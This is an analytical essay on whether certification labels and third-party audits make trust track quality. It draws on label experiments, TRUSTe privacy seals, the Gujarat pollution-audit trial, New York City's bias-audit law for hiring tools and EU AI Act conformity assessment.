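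A label with several levels reduces this ambiguity, because a poor product can carry a low rating instead of no label. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people fictional smart fridges and voice assistants, with or without a traffic-light label for trustworthiness. People trusted products with higher ratings more, had stronger intentions to use them and thought they were worth more. They judged products without a label much like those with a middling rating, which would be too generous in a market where most products are poor.

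### Labels that made little difference

In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser at an online bank should invest for them. One group had an AI adviser and no information about its quality. A second group had the same adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing body best known for inspecting cars. A third group read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the AI would work correctly. The fourth group had a human adviser.

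| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI with a certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI with a proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof raised trust. The groups shown them gave slightly lower ratings than the group with no information, but the differences could easily be due to chance. With about 130 people in each group, the results make a gain of much more than 0.1 points unlikely.

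An effect on investments is harder to rule out. People gave the AI with a proof about €4,300 more on average than the AI without information, but the margin of error is roughly €7,600. Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might influence behaviour without people being aware of it. That is possible, but the difference may also be due to chance.

People responded much more strongly to the adviser's results. The researchers told half of them that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Those who read about a gain rated its dependability at 4.91 out of 7, and those who read about a loss rated it at 3.42. Tausch and colleagues consider this a problem because an adviser's returns depend partly on luck, not just on how careful it is. But the text they read attributed the result to the adviser's strategy as well as to the market, so people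 had some reason to give the adviser credit or blame.

An earlier study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), also found that seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, though they did raise it among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Participants most wanted verification, but seals for verified systems were the ones they understood least.

Asked who should award a label, 49% of respondents in the Swiss survey named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company.

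It is reasonable for people to want labels from an issuer with nothing to sell. But if they trust a label as much as they trust its issuer, they are replacing one thing they can't check with another. A respected institution that audits carelessly could then mislead more people than an obscure one.

### Why the results conflict

The studies used different scales, so the table below gives each change in trust as a share of its scale's full range. For the experiments with the "trustworthy AI" label, the table shows trust in the system's competence.

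| Participants and label | Comparison | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| 302 Swiss adults, Digital Trust Label, major decisions | Same people, before and after | +9% |
| 128 people, short "trustworthy AI" label | Separate groups | +16% |
| 232 people, short "trustworthy AI" label | Separate groups | +34% |
| 232 people, long "trustworthy AI" label | Separate groups | +44% |
| 846 British adults, long "trustworthy AI" label | Separate groups | +13% |
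| 520 people in Germany, TÜV certificate or proof | Separate groups | About −3% |

The largest effects and the finding of no effect both came from comparisons between separate groups. The results therefore can't conflict mainly because before-and-after designs tend to exaggerate effects.

Tausch and colleagues also mention a possible "trust tipping point" above which a seal can't increase trust, but that doesn't fit well either. Without a label, the German participants rated their trust in the AI adviser at 54% of the way up the scale, and the British participants rated the competence of their unlabelled systems at almost exactly the same point. The scales contain different questions, but nothing suggests that the Germans' ratings had much less room to rise.

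TÜV's certificate had no effect, even though TÜV is a household name in Germany, while British participants responded to a label from an unnamed foundation. The issuer's fame should have produced the opposite pattern. TÜV was not yet certifying AI systems at the time, but few participants are likely to have known this.

A better explanation is what the researchers told people about the labels. De Almeida and colleagues told the British participants that experts had verified that the system met criteria for trustworthy AI, then asked them how trustworthy it was. People may partly have repeated what they had just read. Tausch and colleagues told people that TÜV had checked the adviser's standards and processes, but added that this did not ensure that it "functions correctly". Someone who took that warning seriously had little reason to trust the adviser more. If the wording explains the difference,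 telling people honestly about a certificate's limits may remove much of its effect on trust.

The amount of other information people have may matter too. The German participants went through a simulated interview with the adviser and looked at a proposed portfolio before deciding, so the certificate was one detail among many. People who judged MyJob saw little besides a short description and the label. Real products are more like the German study, since users also see the brand, the price and the answers.

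The British experiment found no difference between high and low stakes. The Swiss study reported a larger effect for major decisions, but its results also show little difference once we allow for the higher starting point of minor decisions. The two studies therefore conflict less than they appear to. The stakes in both were imaginary, with no real risk of a lost job or a wrong diagnosis.

### Attitudes and behaviour

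Most of the label studies measured what people said about systems they never used. Research on automation found long before chatbots that trust and reliance can differ. In the German experiment, people invested imaginary money, and trust explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much they invested.

A certification label could therefore raise the ratings people give in a survey without changing their use of AI. The opposite is also possible, since people might rely on a certified product without ever thinking about its label.

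The simulated market of Erlei and colleagues is more informative here because people made choices for money, even if each choice was worth only ten pence. Their results also suggest looking separately at how often people use AI, which the accuracy figures barely changed, and which AI they use, which the figures changed a good deal.

### Whether trust followed quality

A label may change behaviour without making trust better calibrated. Suppose people rely on good and bad tools alike for half of their decisions, and a label raises that share by 20 percentage points. If the certifier labels 90% of good tools and 20% of bad ones, average reliance rises to 68% for good tools and 54% for bad ones. If it instead labels 80% of bad tools, average reliance on them rises to 66%, only 2 points below that on good tools.

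An experiment that compares one product with and without a label would show the same 20-point gain whether or not the people the label persuaded were right, because it measures only how persuasive the label is.

None of the studies by Scharowski, de Almeida and Tausch and their colleagues varied how good the AI was, which limits what they can establish. Tausch and colleagues varied the investment result, but luck could have produced either one. Pfeuffer varied the rating on the label and showed that people can tell a good rating from a bad one, but the products were fictional and had no actual quality for the ratings to match. People would presumably have responded to a false rating in the same way as to an accurate one.

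The laboratory markets did vary quality. In the market for AI tools, a truthful but incomplete accuracy figure steered people away from bad tools and nearly offset a doubling of bad tools from three to six. In the credence goods market, customers who could see an AI's goal favoured the experts whose AI served both sides. These results are the best signs so far that information can make trust depend on quality. In both markets, the researchers guaranteed the information was accurate, apart from an error rate they set themselves.

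The label studies are still useful because strict certification doesn't help if users ignore the label, and the German results suggest they might. A persuasive label from a strict certifier would improve people's choices.

A better experiment would combine the two approaches. Researchers could give people real AI systems of known and different quality, labeled by a certifier that passes either few or many of the bad ones. They could tell some participants how strict the certifier is and leave others to guess. If the label works, people should rely more on the good systems than on the bad ones, and should respond less to a label that most bad systems also carry. Some of the systems' answers would need to be ones participants can't check even afterwards, because that is when they most need a certifier. The experiment could show how people respond to a strict or a lenient certifier, but not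 which kind a real market would produce when applicants pay the fees.

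## What earlier seals and audits achieved: website privacy and factory pollution

Websites paid for privacy seals, and factories in the Indian state of Gujarat paid for pollution audits. Researchers obtained separate measurements of the sites and factories, so they could check what the certifiers and auditors reported. Both markets show how strict checkers tend to be when applicants pay them, and a trial in Gujarat also tested what happens when someone else pays.

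### A seal that websites paid for

TRUSTe ran the best-known privacy seal on the web. Its founders included companies that preferred private certification to regulation by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In 1999, the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules. eBay showed the TRUSTe seal on the page where every new user registered.

TRUSTe's seal was not hard to get, according to *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009). A site paid up to $7,999 a year, certified its own practices and agreed to take part in a complaints procedure. Some of TRUSTe's rules repeated duties that sites already had, such as letting people unsubscribe from emails. No rule limited how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer. TRUSTe revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded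 that none required a member to change anything. Its terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

### Certified sites were worse than the rest

To find out how sites behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's programs gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages that arrived. They also used separate virtual computers to install the software that sites offered and scan for spyware. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed tests like these. He looked at about 529,000 of the most visited sites. He also examined BBBOnLine, a smaller rival seal run by the Better Business Bureau.

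| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

If TRUSTe's members had been like other sites, about 23 of them would have failed. Instead, 50 did, far too many to be a coincidence. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal, which is worse than if TRUSTe had awarded seals at random. TRUSTe's members might simply have run more complex sites, which can fail in more ways, so Edelman also compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The difference shrank but did not disappear.

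Visitors who found the seal reassuring were mistaken, because about one in 18 sites with the seal failed, compared with about one in 40 without it. The seal was still only a weak warning sign, since about 95% of certified sites passed.

TRUSTe (2006) responded to an early version of Edelman's study by saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings, because a certifier that refuses 12% of applicants will still have untrustworthy members if enough applicants are untrustworthy.

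A better objection is that Edelman measured the wrong thing. SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, while TRUSTe's rules mainly concerned what sites disclosed about their use of personal data. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still follow those rules. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. If he is right, TRUSTe could have applied its own rules perfectly and still misled people. In the label experiments, people similarly credited a certified AI with caring about their well-being.

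### Why poor sites wanted the seal

Maxmoolah.com, a TRUSTe member, promised free gifts to people who signed up for its partners' offers. In testing, an email address given to the site received 485 emails a week. Its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it could get the seal without lying. A business like this needs strangers to keep entering their details, and a seal beside the form makes that easier. A shop that people already know has less to gain from a seal. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it accepted a site.

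Edelman also expected the membership to get worse over time, because respectable early members would give the seal a reputation that later ones could exploit. He checked TRUSTe's old membership lists against SiteAdvisor's data. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The last figure is lower than 5.4% because it includes members outside the most visited sites.) He had no record of how the sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed their behavior had not changed. The trend fits his explanation, although some sites may also have become careless once they had the seal.

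BBBOnLine charged similar fees, up to $7,000 a year, but examined applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its good result is only weak evidence that a certifier can take applicants' money and still be strict, because with only 287 members the result could be due to chance. Edelman writes that the result also holds among complex sites, but his regression table shows a negative estimate for them. Strictness also hurt BBBOnLine's business. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

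### The reviews that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe promised to recheck its members every year. In November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014) reports that TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and that its chief executive expressed regret but called the problems isolated. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, TRUSTe said it had missed fewer than 10% of its reviews.

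The payment came to less than $200 per missed review, when a single member could pay nearly $8,000 a year, and it arrived as much as eight years late. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. It forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process. The FTC's case concerned what TRUSTe told the public about its reviews, not how well the certified sites treated their visitors.

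### Pollution audits that factories bought

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced a yearly environmental audit for factories likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the firm's licence for inaccurate reports.

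*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. The price alone showed that many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Its low trust matched the quality of the audits, unlike the trust of web users who relied on TRUSTe.

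With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a trial at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others followed new rules in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, on visits they did not announce.
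- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of factories under the old system. For airborne particles, the auditors had put 93% of factories within the legal limit, and 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that band. An auditor inventing a reading would naturally choose one slightly below the limit, because it would pass without drawing attention.

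Across all the pollutants, the new rules closed most of the gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges':

| System | Auditors' readings within the limit | Colleges' readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though some cheating continued. Under the new rules, auditors still reported 39% of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

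Several audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the factory had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

### What the factories did about it

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary). This estimate is much less certain than the one for false reports, and its margin of error runs from almost zero to about 0.4. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. Nearly all of the improvement was in waste water.

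The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The factories that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, because the regulator was far more likely to threaten them. When a factory exceeded the limit by a factor of more than ten, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For factories less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

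Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors in the longer run.

### Which of the four changes mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Auditors under the new rules were already reporting more pollution in the first season, before the bonuses existed. When the bonuses began, reported pollution in that group rose by another 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. The bonuses probably helped, but this evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not assign the bonuses at random.

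The bonuses were probably too small to work alone. The highest and lowest rates differed by 17,500 rupees per audit, while the researchers estimated that an auditor could save about 26,000 by not travelling to the factory or taking samples. An auditor who cared only about those two sums would have invented the readings and accepted the lower pay. Auditors presumably also feared losing future work if the colleges caught them.

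The same figures can be used to work out how large a penalty has to be. If making up a report saves an auditor 26,000 rupees and a recheck has a one in five chance of exposing it, the auditor gains by being honest only if being caught costs more than 130,000 rupees, or about three audit fees. Losing the right to audit would be a large enough penalty, but losing one fee would not, and no penalty would be enough if nobody ever rechecked.

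### Rules for an independent check

The two markets differ in most ways, but they suggest the same four questions about any certifier or auditor.

| | TRUSTe | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the checker? | The website | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The website | The factory | A central fund |
| Who rechecked the work? | Nobody routinely | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges |
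| What did bad work cost the checker? | Under $200 per missed review | In theory, its licence | Lower pay and perhaps future work |

Who chooses the auditor matters as well as who pays. If a central fund paid but factories still picked their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Research on car inspections supports this. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems in other industries, cites evidence that drivers who can choose their inspector prefer lenient ones, and that testing stations lose customers when they fail cars. Stations that can sell a driver other services are also more likely to pass a car that should fail. Auditors should therefore not be seeking consulting work from the clients they audit.

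The fee has to cover the real cost of the work, or auditors will soon stop doing honest audits. But without rechecks, a generous fee doesn't give auditors a reason to report accurately. The rechecker also needs to be independent. The colleges that did the rechecks in Gujarat audited a different class of factory, so they were not competing with the auditors for clients.

Some evidence supports the popular remedy of making auditors change clients every few years. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which auditors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. But a new auditor has to learn the client's business, and the evidence on compulsory rotation is mixed. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, which didn't help much when the factory could also choose the next auditor.

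### From chimneys to AI systems

A chimney gives off a definite amount of dust, and Gujarat's auditors and colleges measured it by the same standard method. That made lying easy to detect, because the auditors' readings were too low on average. A single reading was not enough, since the colleges typically came about ten days after the auditor and emissions could have changed by then.

Some AI tests could work the same way. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on two days, but two testers who put the same thousand medical questions to the same version should find similar error rates. If one of them keeps finding far fewer errors, someone should ask why. AI may even be easier to recheck than a factory, if the company keeps the old version available.

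The version of an AI system that people use will often not be the one that was audited. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to a system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate name the version and conditions it covers, and that it lapse or go to review when these change materially. But experts have not agreed on how large a change must be to count as material, and auditors could not keep up if every small update required a new audit.

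Disagreement about what to measure is a harder problem. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Two auditors could honestly reach opposite verdicts on whether a system is "fair" because they mean different things by the word. A fund cannot pay them for accuracy if nobody can say which is right, and paying them to agree would encourage them to give the expected answer.

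Raji and colleagues think the lessons carry over anyway. Where criteria are vague, they suggest asking narrower questions. For example, an auditor could ask whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of US housing law, rather than whether it is biased. They want a regulator or accreditation body to choose auditors, or a central fund to pay them, and cite the Gujarat trial as evidence. They also point out that disagreement occurs outside AI. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more consistent.

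This is a good answer for questions that can be narrowed. It is less convincing for questions such as whether a company takes safety seriously enough, where a narrow question would miss the point. Raji and colleagues call their evidence selective and say that the parts of an audit system may work only in combination. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious about payment. They want AI companies to stop choosing and paying their own auditors, but do not yet recommend a particular alternative. They cite the Gujarat trial as one of the few tests of one.

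Of the four rules, those about choosing and paying the auditor are the easiest to transfer to AI, because a client can put pressure on an auditor whether or not the right answer is known. But they have drawbacks. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that having a public body appoint private auditors will reduce conflicts of interest, but that bureaucracy may cause delays and the auditors may get less access to evidence than a public authority would. Random assignment also needs enough competent auditors. Gujarat had at least 34 firms doing much the same job in each year of the trial, whereas AI auditors tend to specialise.

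Rechecking AI systems raises a problem that the Gujarat audits did not have, because the second checker may also be an AI. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) warns that an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it examines is likely to share its blind spots. Suppose the system and its auditor each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults will get past both, but if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% will. The correlated auditor would catch only half as many of the system's misses as an independent one, even if it had no financial tie to the company.

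## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring software

A court ordered Gujarat's factories to buy audits. In 2021, New York City passed a similar requirement, Local Law 144, for software that screens people for jobs and promotions. The city began to enforce it in July 2023. It was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports. Job applicants need someone else to do this checking because a rejected applicant rarely learns whether a program ranked her low and can't see how it treated anyone else.

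### What employers must do

The New York City Council's law, *Int. No. 1894-A*, applies to tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) narrows this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people had reached. An employer that gives a software score and an interview equal weight therefore seems to fall outside the law.

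An employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer is responsible for meeting this requirement, even though most employers rent their tools from vendors. An auditor doesn't count as independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a significant financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. The city does not approve auditors, according to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

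The employer must publish a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, and the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that a tool will assess them. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

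### The impact ratio

A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.6. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. For tools that score people instead of selecting them, they replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

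US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate possible discrimination, though not as proof of it. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 must publish that figure, but this law doesn't require the employer to change or drop the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply. In the city's own example of an audit, for a tool that scores "culture fit", 3 of 12 Asian women scored above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives a ratio of 0.33.

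Ratios for small groups are unstable. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This makes statistical sense but hides the results for some minorities. Wright and colleagues found that published reports omitted a fifth of ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

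Pooled data can also hide a disparity. An employer can rely on an audit that combines several employers' records, provided it contributed its own or has never used the tool. The jobs don't have to be similar. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
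| Combined | 480 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.96 |

Employer A could publish the 0.96, and its applicants would have no way to find out about the 0.60.

The impact ratio does not measure whether a tool picks good candidates. A program that chose at random from a large pool would score close to 1. The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it does not test for age bias. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the first US federal case about algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that rejected older applicants.

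### How many employers published anything

In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 trained students look for audit reports and notices. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the largest providers of internships.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
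|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such openings at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit report and a notice. The researchers had added to their sampling pool employers already known to have published audits, so the 5% with a report is probably too high for employers of this kind. The number of notices may be too low, because the students did not apply for jobs and so could not see notices that employers emailed to applicants. By September 2024, a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies with posted reports, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

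The 95% of employers with no visible report may not all have broken the law. Some may not use hiring software of this kind, or may give it too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have hidden the report deep in their websites, or may be breaking the law. An outsider can't tell which is true, because each employer decides whether its tool is covered and doesn't have to explain the decision. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

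Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York.

### Why the published results look so good

The reports that employers did publish contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. But people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a tool can fall below 0.8 for one group while staying above it for all the others, and the 13 different reports published by the 18 employers averaged about 30 ratios each.

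Employers may also be withholding bad results. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. Selective publication could produce results like these. Suppose 40% of audits have poor results, and employers post half of the good reports but only one in 20 of the poor ones. About 6% of posted reports would then show poor results. The auditors in Gujarat falsified readings, but selective publication could mislead the public even if every audit were accurate.

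An employer with a poor audit result has good reason not to publish it, because a ratio of 0.6 would give federal regulators and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case. The city's fines could reach $547,500 for a year of daily violations, more than iTutorGroup paid. But an employer with only a 1% chance of being caught would face an expected fine of about $5,500, and a lawyer might well advise taking that risk.

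### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement of Local Law 144. Timko and Schmidt describe how the law was enforced in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells the bias audits the law requires and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

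The city had reviewed 32 companies that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had identified as publishing audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. Because these violations were only potential and one company could account for several, the count doesn't mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The sample included only employers that had published something, so it left out companies that had ignored the law altogether.

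The city's reviewers had not used their own formal workbook for investigations or consulted the city's technology office, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city mostly waited for complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. Even a working helpline might not have helped much, because the city asks in its guidance for the name and type of the tool. An applicant is unlikely to know these if the employer broke the law by not telling her about the tool.

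In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first claim is weak, since the department had hardly looked and few people knew enough to complain. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its promises included better handling of complaints, more thorough reviews of audits and more use of the technology office's expertise. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found.

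Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's staff later concluded that the department has this power but rarely uses it. If the staff are right, the city could look for more violations without changing the law.

### What changed in 2026

The department now has more capacity to enforce the law. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November alert to clients, describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, known for aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. It lists algorithmic decision-making among his early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing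 existing laws. The department will also have to deal with hidden fees, personalised prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel, so its growth may not bring many more cases under Local Law 144.

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring. It does not change the duties of private employers.

Since 1 January 2026, Illinois's human rights law has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice that AI is in use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Unlike New York's audit law, the ban sets a standard for the outcome, but someone still has to detect the discrimination.

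### Whether applicants trusted the tools more

Neither Wright and colleagues nor the Comptroller's staff measured whether real applicants knew about the audits or trusted the tools more because of them. Applicants' awareness was probably low. Even the students, who were trained and knew what to look for, often failed to find a notice after clicking through an average of 17 pages, or an audit report after 19. Only 31% of the documents they flagged as possible audit reports were actually audit reports. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the information.

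Anyone who found a report would have struggled to act on it, because none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Employers don't have to say that a lower ratio is worse. An applicant who understood the ratio would still have nothing to compare it with. Even if a tool's ratio is a poor 0.7, the recruiters who would otherwise read her application might have a ratio of 0.6, and no law makes employers publish the recruiters' ratio. She may also need the job too much to avoid the employer, in which case applying wouldn't show whether she trusts the software.

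Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, so if the audits raised trust, they probably raised it for nearly every audited tool. Applicants would have had little help in telling fair tools from unfair ones.

### Problems with this law and problems with audits

Better drafting could fix several of these failings without any advance in how people audit AI. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the score. A missing report would then be much stronger evidence of a breach. They also want employers to send reports in a standard format to one public collection, so that applicants would not have to search for them and researchers could follow the ratios over time.

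Other problems, such as clients choosing their own auditors, would affect audits under almost any law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses Local Law 144 to illustrate the problem of rules that leave auditors to decide what access they need, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Publishing bad results can also expose a company to lawsuits wherever discrimination is illegal. Legal protection for employers that publish would encourage them to do so, but could take away a rejected applicant's best evidence.

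Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio. That would give the audit consequences, but it would also give employers a reason to aim just above the minimum. The rules already let employers limit the data to a particular period or region if the audit explains why, and choosing a different period might raise the ratio from 0.79 to 0.81. To catch this, New York would need rechecks like those in Gujarat, done by someone with access to the original hiring records.

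## European conformity assessment and voluntary AI certificates

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for hiring software but lets the maker judge whether its own product meets them. New York, by contrast, makes employers buy an outside audit of their hiring software but sets no result that the software must reach. The EU requirements don't apply yet because lawmakers postponed them in July 2026. Companies can already get voluntary certificates, but three of the better-known ones provide little information about how often an AI system's answers are right.

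### From requirements to CE mark

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas: biometrics (such as face recognition), critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. AI is also high-risk if it performs a safety function in certain products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts and medical devices.

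A maker can take a system out of the Annex III group by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a minor preparatory task. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the maker must document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can ask to see the reasons. Employers also decide for themselves whether New York's law covers them, but they don't have to record the decision.

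Suppose a company makes a program that ranks job applicants. Once the rules apply, it will have to take these steps to sell the program in the EU:

1. Meet the technical requirements. The company must identify and reduce risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation, make the program keep logs, give employers instructions, allow for human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and security.
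2. Run a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the program.
3. Carry out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements.
4. Sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, the two letters already found on toys and phone chargers.
5. Register the program in an EU database.
6. Monitor the program after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities.

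The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but the maker has to state the program's accuracy in the instructions, which go to the employer and not to the applicants the program ranks.

### Who does the assessing

The maker of hiring software does the whole assessment itself, without outside involvement. Under the internal control procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, it checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that it designed the program as documented.

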